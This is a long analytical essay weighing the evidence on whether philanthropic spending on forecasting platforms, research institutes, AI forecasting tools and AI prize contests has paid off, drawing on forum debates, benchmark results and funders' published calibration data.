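Abramovitch thinks people should start with a problem and then choose a tool. In this view, supporters of forecasting start with forecasting and ask how it could improve decisions, much as cryptocurrency enthusiasts look for uses for blockchains. Abramovitch argues that if the forecasts themselves were valuable, funders would mostly have hired teams of forecasters or subsidised markets on important questions, but they mostly paid for platforms and software.

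Abramovitch had made a similar complaint two years earlier, in the comments on Tereick's *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024), the forum version of the launch announcement. Abramovitch wrote that nobody seemed to be paying three teams of three forecasters to compete on AI timelines. Tereick called the complaint "directionally true" but overstated, because Open Philanthropy had never funded Manifold, FRI is not a platform, and Metaculus also offers the services of professional forecasters.

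Bad predictions were a problem long before forecasting platforms existed. Anyone who makes a grant implicitly predicts that the recipient will achieve something, and several commenters want people to state such predictions openly. Another commenter points out that inventors often develop a tool before it has a good use, and that steam engines and light bulbs failed for decades. But many inventions that never worked also failed for decades, so funders can't tell from this history when to persist.

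*Forecasting is Not Overrated and It's Probably Funded Appropriately* (2026), a reply signed only "Ben", defends spending on forecasting platforms by comparing them to Wikipedia. Ben argues that funding Wikipedia did more good than hiring encyclopedia writers would have, and that tens of thousands of people a day now get information from Metaculus and Manifold. The comparison depends on how well the platforms answer important questions. One person who had posted questions on Metaculus reported that they usually attracted too few forecasts to be informative.

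Abramovitch would rather ask three smart people. Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on a platform that collects forecasts of social science results, replied that asking people is a kind of forecasting, and that research can improve it. In Vivalt's work, averaging several forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remaining error by about 60% again, leaving roughly 16% of the original. Five to ten forecasts were enough to get most of the gain from averaging. However, Vivalt's forecasters usually know the subject, so the result may not apply to technical questions on a public website.

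### The demand for visible results

Abramovitch puts the spending near $100 million and argues that it should have produced visible successes. The post's examples of success in other causes include about 200,000 lives saved by bednets from the Against Malaria Foundation, hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and AI laws that have passed or nearly passed. Abramovitch knows of hardly any case in which a forecast demonstrably improved an important decision.

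Oliver Habryka, who runs the Lighthaven conference venue in California, offered an example of a decision informed by forecasts. He used prediction markets on nuclear war to set a threshold for evacuating the venue and to decide how many emergency supplies to keep. Abramovitch found this interesting but was not persuaded. The decision is real, but small relative to the amount of money the field has received.

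It also shows that users need to interpret a market's price with care. Another commenter observed that traders have little reason to bet on the end of the world, because they couldn't enjoy their winnings. If a nuclear attack had a 25% chance of making money worthless, traders would largely ignore a quarter of the cases in which the attack happens, and a price of 3% would correspond to a true risk of about 4%.

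Forecasts may have contributed to one of Abramovitch's own examples. A commenter suggests that research on how hard it is to produce cheap lab-grown meat moved millions of dollars to better options, such as campaigns against cages. Another commenter doubts that the research moved opinion in the right direction.

Other claimed benefits are too diffuse to trace. One commenter credits prediction markets with making the media more careful about probabilities since 2016, when some outlets gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning the US presidential election. But in October 2016 two forecasting sites, PredictIt and PredictWise, gave her 83% and 91%. On the eve of the vote, the *New York Times* gave her 84% and Nate Silver's FiveThirtyEight only 68%. Defenders reply that PredictIt limited each user to $850 per market and that today's markets are much larger. Today's markets may be better as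 a result, but that doesn't show that they made the media more careful.

Rosenberg's comparison of FRI with think tanks and public data projects is also a reply to this demand. A bednet charity can count its nets and use trials to estimate how many deaths each one prevents. To measure a forecast's effect the same way, an evaluator would have to know what an official would have decided without it. Abramovitch replies that this is difficult but not impossible, and that FRI could estimate how much each changed decision was worth and how much more likely its research made the change.

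Vivalt suggests that people in the field pool what they know and attempt such estimates. The organisations they know to be interested in forecasts together spend more than $100 billion a year, although Vivalt expects most to do nothing substantial with forecasts. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending and made it 1% more effective, the gain would be $10 million a year. Both percentages are illustrative. If each were 0.1%, the gain would be $100,000 a year. Abramovitch distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny percentage by a huge number. Vivalt answers that an organisation could track the share of its budget that forecasts inform. Vivalt is also planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions.

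Strictly requiring visible results would also rule out funding much other work. One commenter noticed that Abramovitch's list of successes contains no advance in technical AI safety, so someone who would stop funding forecasting for lack of visible results would need a reason to keep funding that research. The money saved would probably not go to bednets or hen welfare, because most forecasting grants come from budgets for AI and other catastrophic risks.

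### Past losses and the next dollar

Some funders practise "hits-based giving", funding many long shots in the hope that a few huge successes will make up for the failures. Abramovitch agrees that this could justify the first forecasting grants. But the strategy works only if the funder checks for huge successes and stops funding when none appear.

An adviser at Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, agrees with Abramovitch that enthusiasm for forecasting has exceeded what the evidence supports, but thinks it is too early to call the work a failure. FRI had existed for little more than three years when Abramovitch wrote. But Open Philanthropy first funded Tetlock in 2016, and supporters could always ask for more time. Abramovitch asked Rosenberg when, if ever, it would be reasonable to give up.

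At the launch in 2024, Tereick spoke of judging the programme in five to ten years, but Coefficient Giving stopped after about two. On 25 February 2026, two months before Abramovitch's post, Coefficient Giving announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* that the Forecasting Fund was winding down and would support fewer projects than planned from a call worth $8–10 million. The update gave no reason. Abramovitch welcomed the closure but still expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in each of 2026 and 2027.

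A programme that has wasted money may still merit another grant. One commenter imagines a programme that has cost $100 million and produced $10 million of value. If another $10 million would raise the total value to $30 million, a funder should spend it, because the new money would produce twice its cost in value, even though the programme as a whole would still be a failure.

The arithmetic is correct, but the example assumes that the new money will do 20 times as much good per dollar as the old. Abramovitch replies that supporters of almost any failed project could make the same promise. Past results are evidence about future ones, so a funder needs a specific reason to expect such an improvement. The commenter's reason is that new grants could pay for helping officials use forecasts rather than for making forecasts more accurate. Rosenberg's reason is that AI may soon cut the cost of a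 good forecast by a factor of more than 100. Either change could make future grants much better than past ones, but neither is a reason to renew the old grants unchanged.

### Forecasting as a community hobby

Abramovitch attributes the continued funding to culture. Effective altruists donate part of their income because they think it does good, but they also have customs that have little to do with impact, such as living in group houses. Abramovitch thinks forecasting is one of these customs. It is an enjoyable game in which players get to be right when others are wrong, and it feels like useful work because someone who corrects a market from 57% to 53% can believe they have improved the world's knowledge. Abramovitch estimates that the community has spent thousands of person-years this way.

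Several people raised this worry when the programme launched. A commenter called Grayden had yet to see a robust case for spending charitable funds on forecasting, and wrote that it attracts curious people with scientific backgrounds who like games. Another, MWStory, argued that the hobby was distorting priorities because thousands of effective altruists knew forecasting only from competitions designed to be fun, and so seldom discussed what decision-makers needed.

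MWStory gave the example of INFER, a platform meant to serve policymakers, and asked who read its reports, whether the people writing its questions understood the available policies, and whether they had regular contact with senior officials. These were reasonable things to ask, because Open Philanthropy had given a University of Maryland laboratory almost $8 million for two platforms to help answer policymakers' questions.

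Habryka replied that effective altruists were interested in forecasting long before the game-like platforms existed, and that their interest was about as strong a decade earlier as in 2024. This is a good answer to the claim that the games created the interest, though the games may still have influenced what people built. Another commenter noted that forecasting for governments is usually private and much more boring than the public competitions. Also, a few large institutions make the funding decisions, not the hobbyists.

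If the cultural explanation is right, it is a reason to examine the evidence more strictly, because a community that likes an activity may not ask hard questions about it. The explanation doesn't show that the work is useless, since people enjoy plenty of useful work.

### Whether useful tools spread by themselves

Abramovitch believes that very useful products spread fast without subsidy, as AI chatbots did with little advertising. Almost everyone important has heard of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, yet people use them mainly to bet on sports. Abramovitch compares forecasting to a startup that blames poor sales on its marketing, and advises investors to avoid such startups.

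In 2024 a commenter called SuperDuperForecasting asked which paying clients FRI and Metaculus had. The commenter argued that researchers had known how to find good forecasters since at least 2012 but hadn't worked out how to make forecasts matter. A client told that Vladimir Putin has a 26% chance of losing power within two years may well ask what that would mean for Ukraine. The forecasts had apparently changed little even among effective altruists, who worry more about human extinction than superforecasters do but did not seem to have moved their money in response to the forecasts.

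A defender of forecasting answers that seat belts, childproof medicine caps and vaccinations were useful but needed heavy promotion. These examples show that useful things don't always spread by themselves. However, researchers can measure how many injuries a seat belt prevents, and nobody has comparable evidence on how much forecasts improve decisions. The comparison therefore supports promoting forecasts only after somebody has shown that they help.

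Weak demand may also reflect the buyers' incentives. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson discussed why companies and governments spend huge sums on forecasts but seldom check their accuracy, a puzzle that Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner had raised. Michael Dickens, a commenter on the 2024 announcement, suggested one reason, that executives gain little personally if better predictions raise the share price but look foolish if their own predictions turn out wrong. MWStory asked why the owners of businesses, who would keep the gains, weren't paying either. Tereick proposed a different reason, that nobody wants to do the work of figuring out how to use judgmental forecasts when competitors could copy the answer.

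If buyers don't care about accuracy, weak sales don't prove that accurate forecasts are worthless. But those buyers won't act on a more accurate forecast either, so a donor would also have to pay to get forecasts used. This is a serious problem for grants meant to influence governments. Adam Siegel, who has run prediction markets for companies and governments since 2006, says the field's grants often had that aim.

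Some organisations do pay for forecasts. Abramovitch claimed that the Swift Centre had received millions of dollars in funding, but accepted a correction from one of its representatives, who said that it earns most of its income from organisations that want forecasts for their own decisions. The representative agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money, most of it misspent on platforms and research, but said that nobody had funded applying forecasts to real decisions.

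### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Much of the evidence for FRI's influence is confidential. Rosenberg says its work has affected important decisions at AI companies and government agencies, but can publish few details. The Swift Centre gives a similar answer about its work with AI companies. Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and reconsider after seeing the evidence.

Clients often have good reasons for secrecy, but it keeps outsiders from telling whether the work had an important effect or none. Rosenberg agrees that it isn't enough to say that forecasting "informed" a policy. FRI has shown its case studies mainly to its funders and let them judge the value. It also sets targets for prominent citations, which anyone can check, but a citation shows only that someone noticed the research.

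Abramovitch also warned Rosenberg that people with jobs in forecasting should expect to overrate it. Rosenberg and several other defenders disclosed such an interest, although Vivalt receives no pay for forecasting work. People who want the money spent differently can have interests too. Two people from the Swift Centre criticised grants to large platforms and institutions, and their small organisation might benefit if funders redirected that money. These interests are a reason to trust documents over testimony, but the important documents are private.

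### Competing with other AI grants

Another critic observed that Rosenberg's defence would have little left without its arguments about AI. The critic argued that if FRI's forecasting is really a branch of AI safety, it should compete for funding with other AI safety work. The critic also thought supporters of forecasting research kept asserting its importance without evidence, but did not want to end the research.

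Rosenberg broadly accepted this but did not concede that FRI would fare worse in the comparison. Rosenberg also admitted to "a lot of genuine uncertainty" about whether the research will have enough impact.

How large the spending looks depends on the comparison. In 2024 Tereick defended the programme partly by arguing that forecasting had received only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending. The same money would be a larger share of its AI spending alone, where forecasting would have to compete with safety research and policy work.

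Another possibility is that forecasting could help other causes but AI has absorbed most of the interest. One commenter asked how much time the leaders of charities outside AI spend looking for forecasts that could change their decisions, and whom they would ask for one. Vivalt gives an example from economics, where researchers planning an experiment can use forecasts of its likely effect to decide how many participants they need, which can save money. Vivalt says this use has only begun to spread.

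Coefficient Giving had already moved closer to the test the critic wanted when it closed the Forecasting Fund. Its forecasting grants now come from other funds, of which it names only Navigating Transformative AI.

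## The argument for funding only some kinds of forecasting

Several people who accept much of Abramovitch's criticism would still fund part of the field. Some want long reports and scenarios instead of crowd forecasts, while others want small experiments in how institutions make decisions. Another proposal would make forecasting projects compete for money with all other work on the same danger. The choice has become harder since mid-2026, because AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters and cost far less.

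### Deep reports instead of crowds

When Open Philanthropy launched its forecasting programme in 2024, Eli Lifland commented that most of its forecasting grants looked much less valuable than its AI safety grants. He left Epoch AI out of the comparison because he saw its work as more about AI than forecasting. Two years later, in reply to Abramovitch, Lifland wrote that he was much more excited about *AI 2027* and Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations than about crowd forecasts. He thinks such work is valuable mainly for introducing new frameworks, and less for its specific numbers.

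A framework in this sense breaks a large question into parts. Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors, for example, estimated AI timelines partly by comparing the computation that AI might need with the computation that brains use. A reader who doubts an input can change it and see how the answer moves, which isn't possible with the median of a crowd's forecasts. A crowd can also only answer questions that somebody has thought to ask.

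The drawback is that nobody can score a framework, so a funder who buys deep reports has to rely on reviewers who may share the writer's assumptions. Lifland also has a stake in the comparison, since he moved to this kind of work.

Lifland also has doubts about superforecasters. A person earns the label by doing well among the fairly few people who make about 100 forecasts on a public site, and Lifland guessed that 30–60% of full-time AI safety workers could earn it if they spent the time. He also expects competent specialists to beat competent generalists in many subjects. Few people, for example, would expect a superforecaster to predict a grant's results better than a grantmaker. Chess is at one extreme, since only a strong player can predict the best move, and geopolitics is at the other. Lifland finds it very unclear where long-range questions about AI fall in this range.

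The 30–60% figure is a guess, but a good record of forecasting elections and wars is weak evidence of skill at predicting AI. AI experts aren't necessarily better at it, because knowing how to build a model is different from knowing how fast models will improve.

Lifland also ranked the forecasting grants he would find most exciting, without claiming that any met Open Philanthropy's standard for work on catastrophic risks. He preferred AI projects partly because he thought superintelligence had roughly a 15% chance of arriving by 2027.

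| Grant, in rough order of preference | What it could achieve | Lifland's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for forecasting and reasoning | Steer people towards what is true instead of what sounds right | People may ignore the tools on subjects tied to status or group loyalty |
| Forecasts of particular AI dangers by people with expertise, strong forecasting records or ideally both | Inform AI companies' risk assessments and safety policies | A superforecaster review of a report on AI risk was not very useful |
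| AI tournaments with large prizes | Cover more important questions as AI improves | Past tournaments probably improved almost no important decisions |
| Questions on which AI safety researchers disagree | Test rival theories of how AI could become dangerous | Earlier attempts had little success |

Lifland still runs one crowd exercise, an annual survey in which hundreds of people predict AI benchmark scores and revenue a year ahead. It is meant to show whether AI is moving faster than people expected and to identify who predicts well, and he does not expect it to inform particular decisions. Although the 2026 edition took only 18 hours of his time and perhaps 20 to 60 hours of other people's, he thought it was borderline whether to run it. But he expects crowd forecasts to become more useful as advanced AI gets closer, because important questions will be easier to define and forecasters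 will have better trends to extrapolate.

### *AI 2027* and the danger of crying wolf

*AI 2027* is the best-known example of the work Lifland prefers. He wrote it with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and two others, and they published it in April 2025. It is about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its AI research. By June 2027, most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. In one of the two endings, a robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean by early 2030.

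A forecaster at the Swift Centre argues that *AI 2027* is the kind of tangible result Abramovitch asks for, because it changed public discussion and decisions. The forecaster believes the US vice president read it. That would be unusual reach for a forecasting project, but it wouldn't show that *AI 2027* changed any decision.

Abramovitch thinks the scenario will do harm because, when its dates pass without the predicted events, people who warn about AI will look like the boy who cried wolf. Lifland is also "quite worried" about this but very unsure how large the effect will be. He guesses that many people will still give the scenario's writers some credit if OpenBrain's real counterparts stop needing most of their researchers in 2030, which would take a little over twice as long as the scenario allowed. He says most discussion has been about whether events are moving in the scenario's direction,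 and that many readers understood the dates were not confident predictions. He concedes that the reception may have been kind only because events have so far resembled the story.

Abramovitch and Lifland have compared odds on one of the story's wilder predictions, that the robot economy will occupy at least 20% of the oceans at the end of 2032. Abramovitch offered to bet against it. Lifland agreed that it was more likely than not to be wrong, but gave it about a one-in-three chance of being right. If it is wrong, that would therefore be only weak evidence against Lifland's own forecasts, though most readers know only the story.

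A scenario with dozens of dated events will almost certainly get some of them wrong, and its writers can fairly say they meant it as an illustration. But precise dates also make a story vivid and attract readers. Kokotajlo's median forecast was later than the dates in the scenario, which has already caused an outcry. A funder of such work could cheaply reduce the risk that readers take the dates as the writers' forecasts by asking the writers to print their own probabilities beside the main events.

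### Small experiments in how institutions decide

The Swift Centre forecaster also thinks Coefficient Giving supported the wrong organisations. Most of the money went to large platforms and institutions, including a lot to Metaculus, which didn't clearly change much. The forecaster would have preferred smaller and stranger projects in mechanism design, the design of rules that lead people pursuing their own interests to a good collective result. The joint-stock company and democracy are successful examples. Even a famous technology company can have a badly dysfunctional decision process, so a better method could be worth a great deal. But the forecaster says almost nobody pays for the research because it promises no quick success.

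Abramovitch says it is "a bit of a cop out" to defend forecasting by arguing that funders spent the money badly. The Swift Centre forecaster does not name a small project that has improved an institution. The proposal's main advantage is that failed experiments would cost little. Metaculus's 2022 grant of $5.5 million would have paid for 55 experiments at $100,000 each, and a funder could have stopped after the first ten.

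### A separate budget or a shared one

A funder can give forecasting no budget of its own instead of choosing between methods in advance. A team working on AI or biosecurity then pays for a forecast only if it looks better than the team's other options. One commenter on Abramovitch's post expected this to make forecasting grants more useful, because the teams would presumably judge them by the same criteria as everything else. Abramovitch saw pros and cons in both arrangements and cared more about whether the grants continued.

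Some AI budgets already work this way. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals includes research on timelines, on "takeoff speeds" (how quickly AI might go from modest to overwhelming abilities) and on reference class forecasting, which starts from how often similar things have happened. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund that will also support forecasting.

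Letting each team decide separately what to fund disadvantages work that helps several teams a little. Suppose a forecasting platform costs $1 million a year and is worth $400,000 to each of a funder's AI, biosecurity and global health teams. The total benefit is $1.2 million, so the funder should pay for it. But each team declines because it would be paying $1 million for $400,000 of benefit. They could all benefit by splitting the bill, but somebody has to arrange that, and each team would gain most if the other two paid.

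Epoch AI, which Coefficient Giving supports from its AI budget, shows that research can do well without a forecasting budget. But Epoch works on AI, so a single team can see most of its value. A general platform such as Metaculus and the old forecasting team's work with the funder's own grantmakers are at much greater risk of losing support, because their value is spread across teams. A small central budget that matches what other teams are willing to pay would keep most of the competition and still make someone responsible for shared work.

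### AI forecasters on ForecastBench

Each round of FRI's ForecastBench has 500 questions about events that have not yet happened. Epoch AI points out that models therefore cannot have learned the answers in training. Half are "market questions" from prediction sites, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Software generates the other half from regularly updated databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

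The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

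Some AI systems matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, Cassi's, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

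The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered once. FRI compares them with newer systems using a statistical adjustment that it admits becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated, whereas its own teams discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells those teams' forecasts, but the objection is fair because ForecastBench shows parity with the median of people working separately, which is easier to match than a good team.

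Another weakness of market questions is that forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their answers are due, so a good score may reflect the traders' skill more than the forecaster's. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the scores of 527 entries. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after correcting for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price forecasters saw, but the scoring uses the more recent and more accurate price from the due date, so the test is a little harsh. Even against the older price, 75% of the entries on the public leaderboard did no better than copying it would have.

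FRI's own baseline models did much better when they were given the market price. On a 100-point index where always answering 50% scores 50, they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models had no access to news, and specialised systems may score much higher than 51.5 without the price. Still, the result should concern funders, because many of the questions they care about have no market price.

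### Bots against Metaculus's best forecasters

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids the stale human scores. In the spring 2026 round, ten of its "Pro" forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 questions that AI bots also answered. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, so a bot could not make the team by being lucky on the shared ones. It then compared the combined forecasts of the two teams.

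For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability), using the probability each team gave to what happened. If the bots gave that outcome 60% and the Pros gave it 73%, the bots score about −20. A score of zero means a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series.

| Round | Bots' average score | Pro lead statistically significant? |
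|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In July 2026, Good Judgment cited the earlier rounds as evidence that people were still far ahead of bots. Metaculus published the spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, that September. The 95% interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which rules out anything like the 20-point gap of a year earlier, though about 100 questions are too few to prove that the teams are equal.

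Pros still took the top four individual places in summer, and six of the top ten. A buyer also has to choose bots carefully, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08. But good bots don't need a large organisation behind them. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best in spring, when outside bot-makers were competing for $50,000 in prizes. This gives some support to the view that small sums spread widely can achieve a lot.

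### What cheap forecasts leave for donors to fund

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). The top bot-makers in Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest spent about $1.40 per question. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) estimates that an AI model can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

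A $5,000 forecast is worth buying only if it is expected to improve a decision by more than $5,000. When a forecast costs $1.40, the price matters less than the time someone spends reading it and working out how to respond. A charity could request a forecast for every grant it makes, or ask the same question under 50 different assumptions. This weakens the case for paying human crowds to produce routine forecasts. People are still needed to choose the questions and provide a standard for testing AI systems, and the market prices that help those systems come largely from human traders.

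Cheap forecasts are most valuable if they can compare policies, but the evidence that they can is weak. About a year before Alexander's article, FRI found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, and FRI was preparing a better test.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a recession would make voters turn to the opposition. A forecaster could then rightly say that the economy will probably be worse if the opposition wins, although the opposition's victory would not be the cause. An AI forecaster can try to separate cause from correlation by making a forecast for every combination of relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but feasible for a machine.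 FRI is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Alexander also notes that AI forecasters, like people, have underestimated AI progress.

Lifland put AI forecasting tools at the top of his list in 2024, but companies are now building them for profit, so a donor's money is less likely to make the difference. Coefficient Giving invited applications for such tools in 2025. It wanted models that could approach or exceed human performance where structured data alone is not enough, and tools for related tasks such as explaining a forecast's reasoning. A separate strand covered AI for sound reasoning more generally. Applications closed on 7 February 2026, and five months later FRI announced that AI had reached parity with superforecasters.

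Donors have a stronger reason to fund independent testing. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to customers, and at least one company attempts causal forecasts. Alexander knows of no study of how well the causal method works. A company has little reason to pay for a public test that might show its product works poorly, even though every customer would benefit from the result.

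## How funders judged the value of these grants

Open Philanthropy has published very little about how it judged the value of its forecasting and AI trend grants, before or after making them. Supporters defend the spending by arguing that better information improves decisions. The funder was well placed to estimate the size of that improvement. The public evidence consists of short grant notices, one study of staff predictions, two prize contests and a few rough valuations by outsiders.

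### What the grant notices contain

Open Philanthropy announced its first grant to AI Impacts in two sentences, which gave the amount, $32,000, and explained that AI Impacts would work on "strategic questions" about the risks of advanced AI. Its notice of the $188,558 grant to Epoch is just as short. In it, Open Philanthropy stated the amount and purpose, mentioned its earlier support and named the budget the money came from. Neither notice contains an estimate of the work's value or a reason for preferring it to other AI grants. Open Philanthropy said that the staff member who investigated its 2018 renewal grant to AI Impacts reviewed the notice of that grant but did not write it.

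Open Philanthropy explained some other grants much more fully. Its *Future of Life Institute General Support* covers a $100,000 grant, the same amount as the AI Impacts renewal, to a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. It includes the funder's reasons for the grant and its reservations. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy said it had written about that $30 million grant mainly because of its size and unusual structure, which suggests it didn't explain every grant at such length.

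Open Philanthropy's staff may well have estimated the value of Epoch's or AI Impacts' work in private, even when the grant notices give no estimate. They recommend grants in internal documents, which usually set out the case for the grant and the main doubts about it, and in December 2025 Coefficient Giving announced a guide to its process for back-of-the-envelope calculations. Outsiders cannot tell whether staff made such estimates, or what they assumed.

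The much smaller Long-Term Future Fund published more of its reasoning. In its *September 2020* (2020), fund manager Adam Gleave explained a $75,000 grant to AI Impacts. AI Impacts had influenced Gleave's view of how and when advanced AI would arrive, and Gleave often heard other researchers cite its work. Much of that work answered obvious questions that nobody else had looked into, partly because universities give little reward for summarising existing sources. Gleave expected the research to help funders decide which projects to support and when.

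That explanation at least includes a decision the research could improve. But Gleave gave no example of a project a funder had chosen differently because of AI Impacts, and no estimate of what such a change would be worth. The grant's size is weak evidence of how valuable the fund thought the research was. The fund often tried to pay a "fair share" of an established organisation's budget, based on its own share of the money in the field, and this grant covered about a fifth of AI Impacts' budget.

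The fund was also open about its doubts. Metaculus asked for $150,000 in 2019 and received $70,000. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), Oliver Habryka, then a manager of the fund, praised the platform but worried that nobody worked on it full time and that it was competing with the better-resourced Good Judgment Project. He also recommended $70,000 for Ozzie Gooen's forecasting software, but warned that getting people to use such tools is very hard. Gooen's previous product had faltered because it had few users. These doubts are useful because a later evaluator can check whether Metaculus found a full-time leader or whether anybody used the software.

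### How well Open Philanthropy predicted its grants' results

Open Philanthropy's grant investigators can add predictions to their internal write-ups, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. They later mark each prediction true or false. Prieto (2022) analysed the results across the whole organisation, including its work on farm animals and vaccines, in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, they had marked 382 true and 361 false.

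| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The predictions were well calibrated: events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied. The exception is the bottom row, where investigators were almost certain but only five of eight events happened. A calibrated forecaster should expect fewer than three misses, but eight predictions are too few to show how overconfident the investigators were.

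Accuracy was otherwise modest. The average Brier score was 0.217, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Prieto splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

Here b is the share of events that came true, about 51%, so the last term is almost exactly 0.25. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates events that will happen from events that won't. It was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, which leaves only about 0.004 for miscalibration. Investigators judged their own uncertainty realistically but had limited ability to tell which predictions would come true. Luke Muehlhauser argues that this is because people can learn calibration by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, whereas resolution requires research. Staff made most of these predictions in seconds or minutes.

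Long-range predictions were no less accurate than short-range ones, perhaps because investigators avoided long-range questions that looked too hard. The scores may overstate accuracy, since the person who made a prediction usually decided whether it had come true. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, and staff had left 115 unassessed, some because the wording was too vague.

The scores measure how accurately investigators predicted a grant's results, so even perfect scores would not show that the grants were worth making. Suppose an investigator gives a 95% chance that a forecasting group will publish a report on time, and it does. The investigator's score is excellent whether the report redirects $100 million or nobody reads it. An investigator who gives a project a 10% chance of success also scores well when it fails. Meeting milestones still matters, because a group that never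 finishes its research can't improve a decision.

Muehlhauser recognised this limit in an internal document that Prieto quotes. He wrote that Open Philanthropy might never know whether its grant caused a grantee's success, but it could check whether the predicted events happened about as often as expected. Some of its predictions came closer to measuring value, such as a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. Others were about whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. Both kinds still depend on the opinions of the funder and its advisers. A more useful prediction for a forecasting grant would be that a named team will move at least $1 million between programmes because of the research.

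Open Philanthropy published only combined results and a few examples from its grant forecasts, so outsiders cannot look up what it expected from Epoch or Metaculus. The charity evaluator GiveWell, by contrast, publishes its forecasts on each grant's page. In one case, Open Philanthropy did check the accuracy of AI forecasts it had commissioned in 2019 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*), which is a more direct measure of value than whether a grantee met a milestone.

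### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by FTX, offered money for arguments that would change its beliefs about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) listed starting probabilities and the changes to them that would earn a prize. The probabilities were Nick Beckstead's own and did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team.

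| Question | Starting probability | Change that would earn $500,000 | Change that would earn $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | To 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | To 30% | None offered |
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | To 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

The smaller prize required raising the 2043 estimate from 20% to 45%. To justify that, the evidence would have to be about 3.3 times as likely if AGI was coming by then as if it wasn't. The larger prize, which paid three times as much, required raising the estimate to 75%, and the evidence would have to be 12 times as likely.

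Beckstead and colleagues wanted large changes in their estimates because these would have clearer consequences for their grants, worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If $300 million depended on the answer, a $1.5 million prize would be half a percent of that sum. But the announcement did not specify which grants the fund would make or cancel if the 2043 estimate reached 10% or 45%. It offered money for changing the fund's beliefs without estimating how much better the resulting decisions would be.

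The main prizes also rewarded persuasion, so a mistaken argument that convinced the judges would have earned as much as a correct one, and nobody could know which it was until 2043. The fund planned a separate panel of superforecasters, chosen by Good Judgment, in case the judges refused to change their minds. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund disagreed, the entrant could still receive at least $200,000. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that superforecasters had shown their skill only on shorter-term events.

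The test never produced a result. FTX filed for bankruptcy while the contest was open, the Future Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

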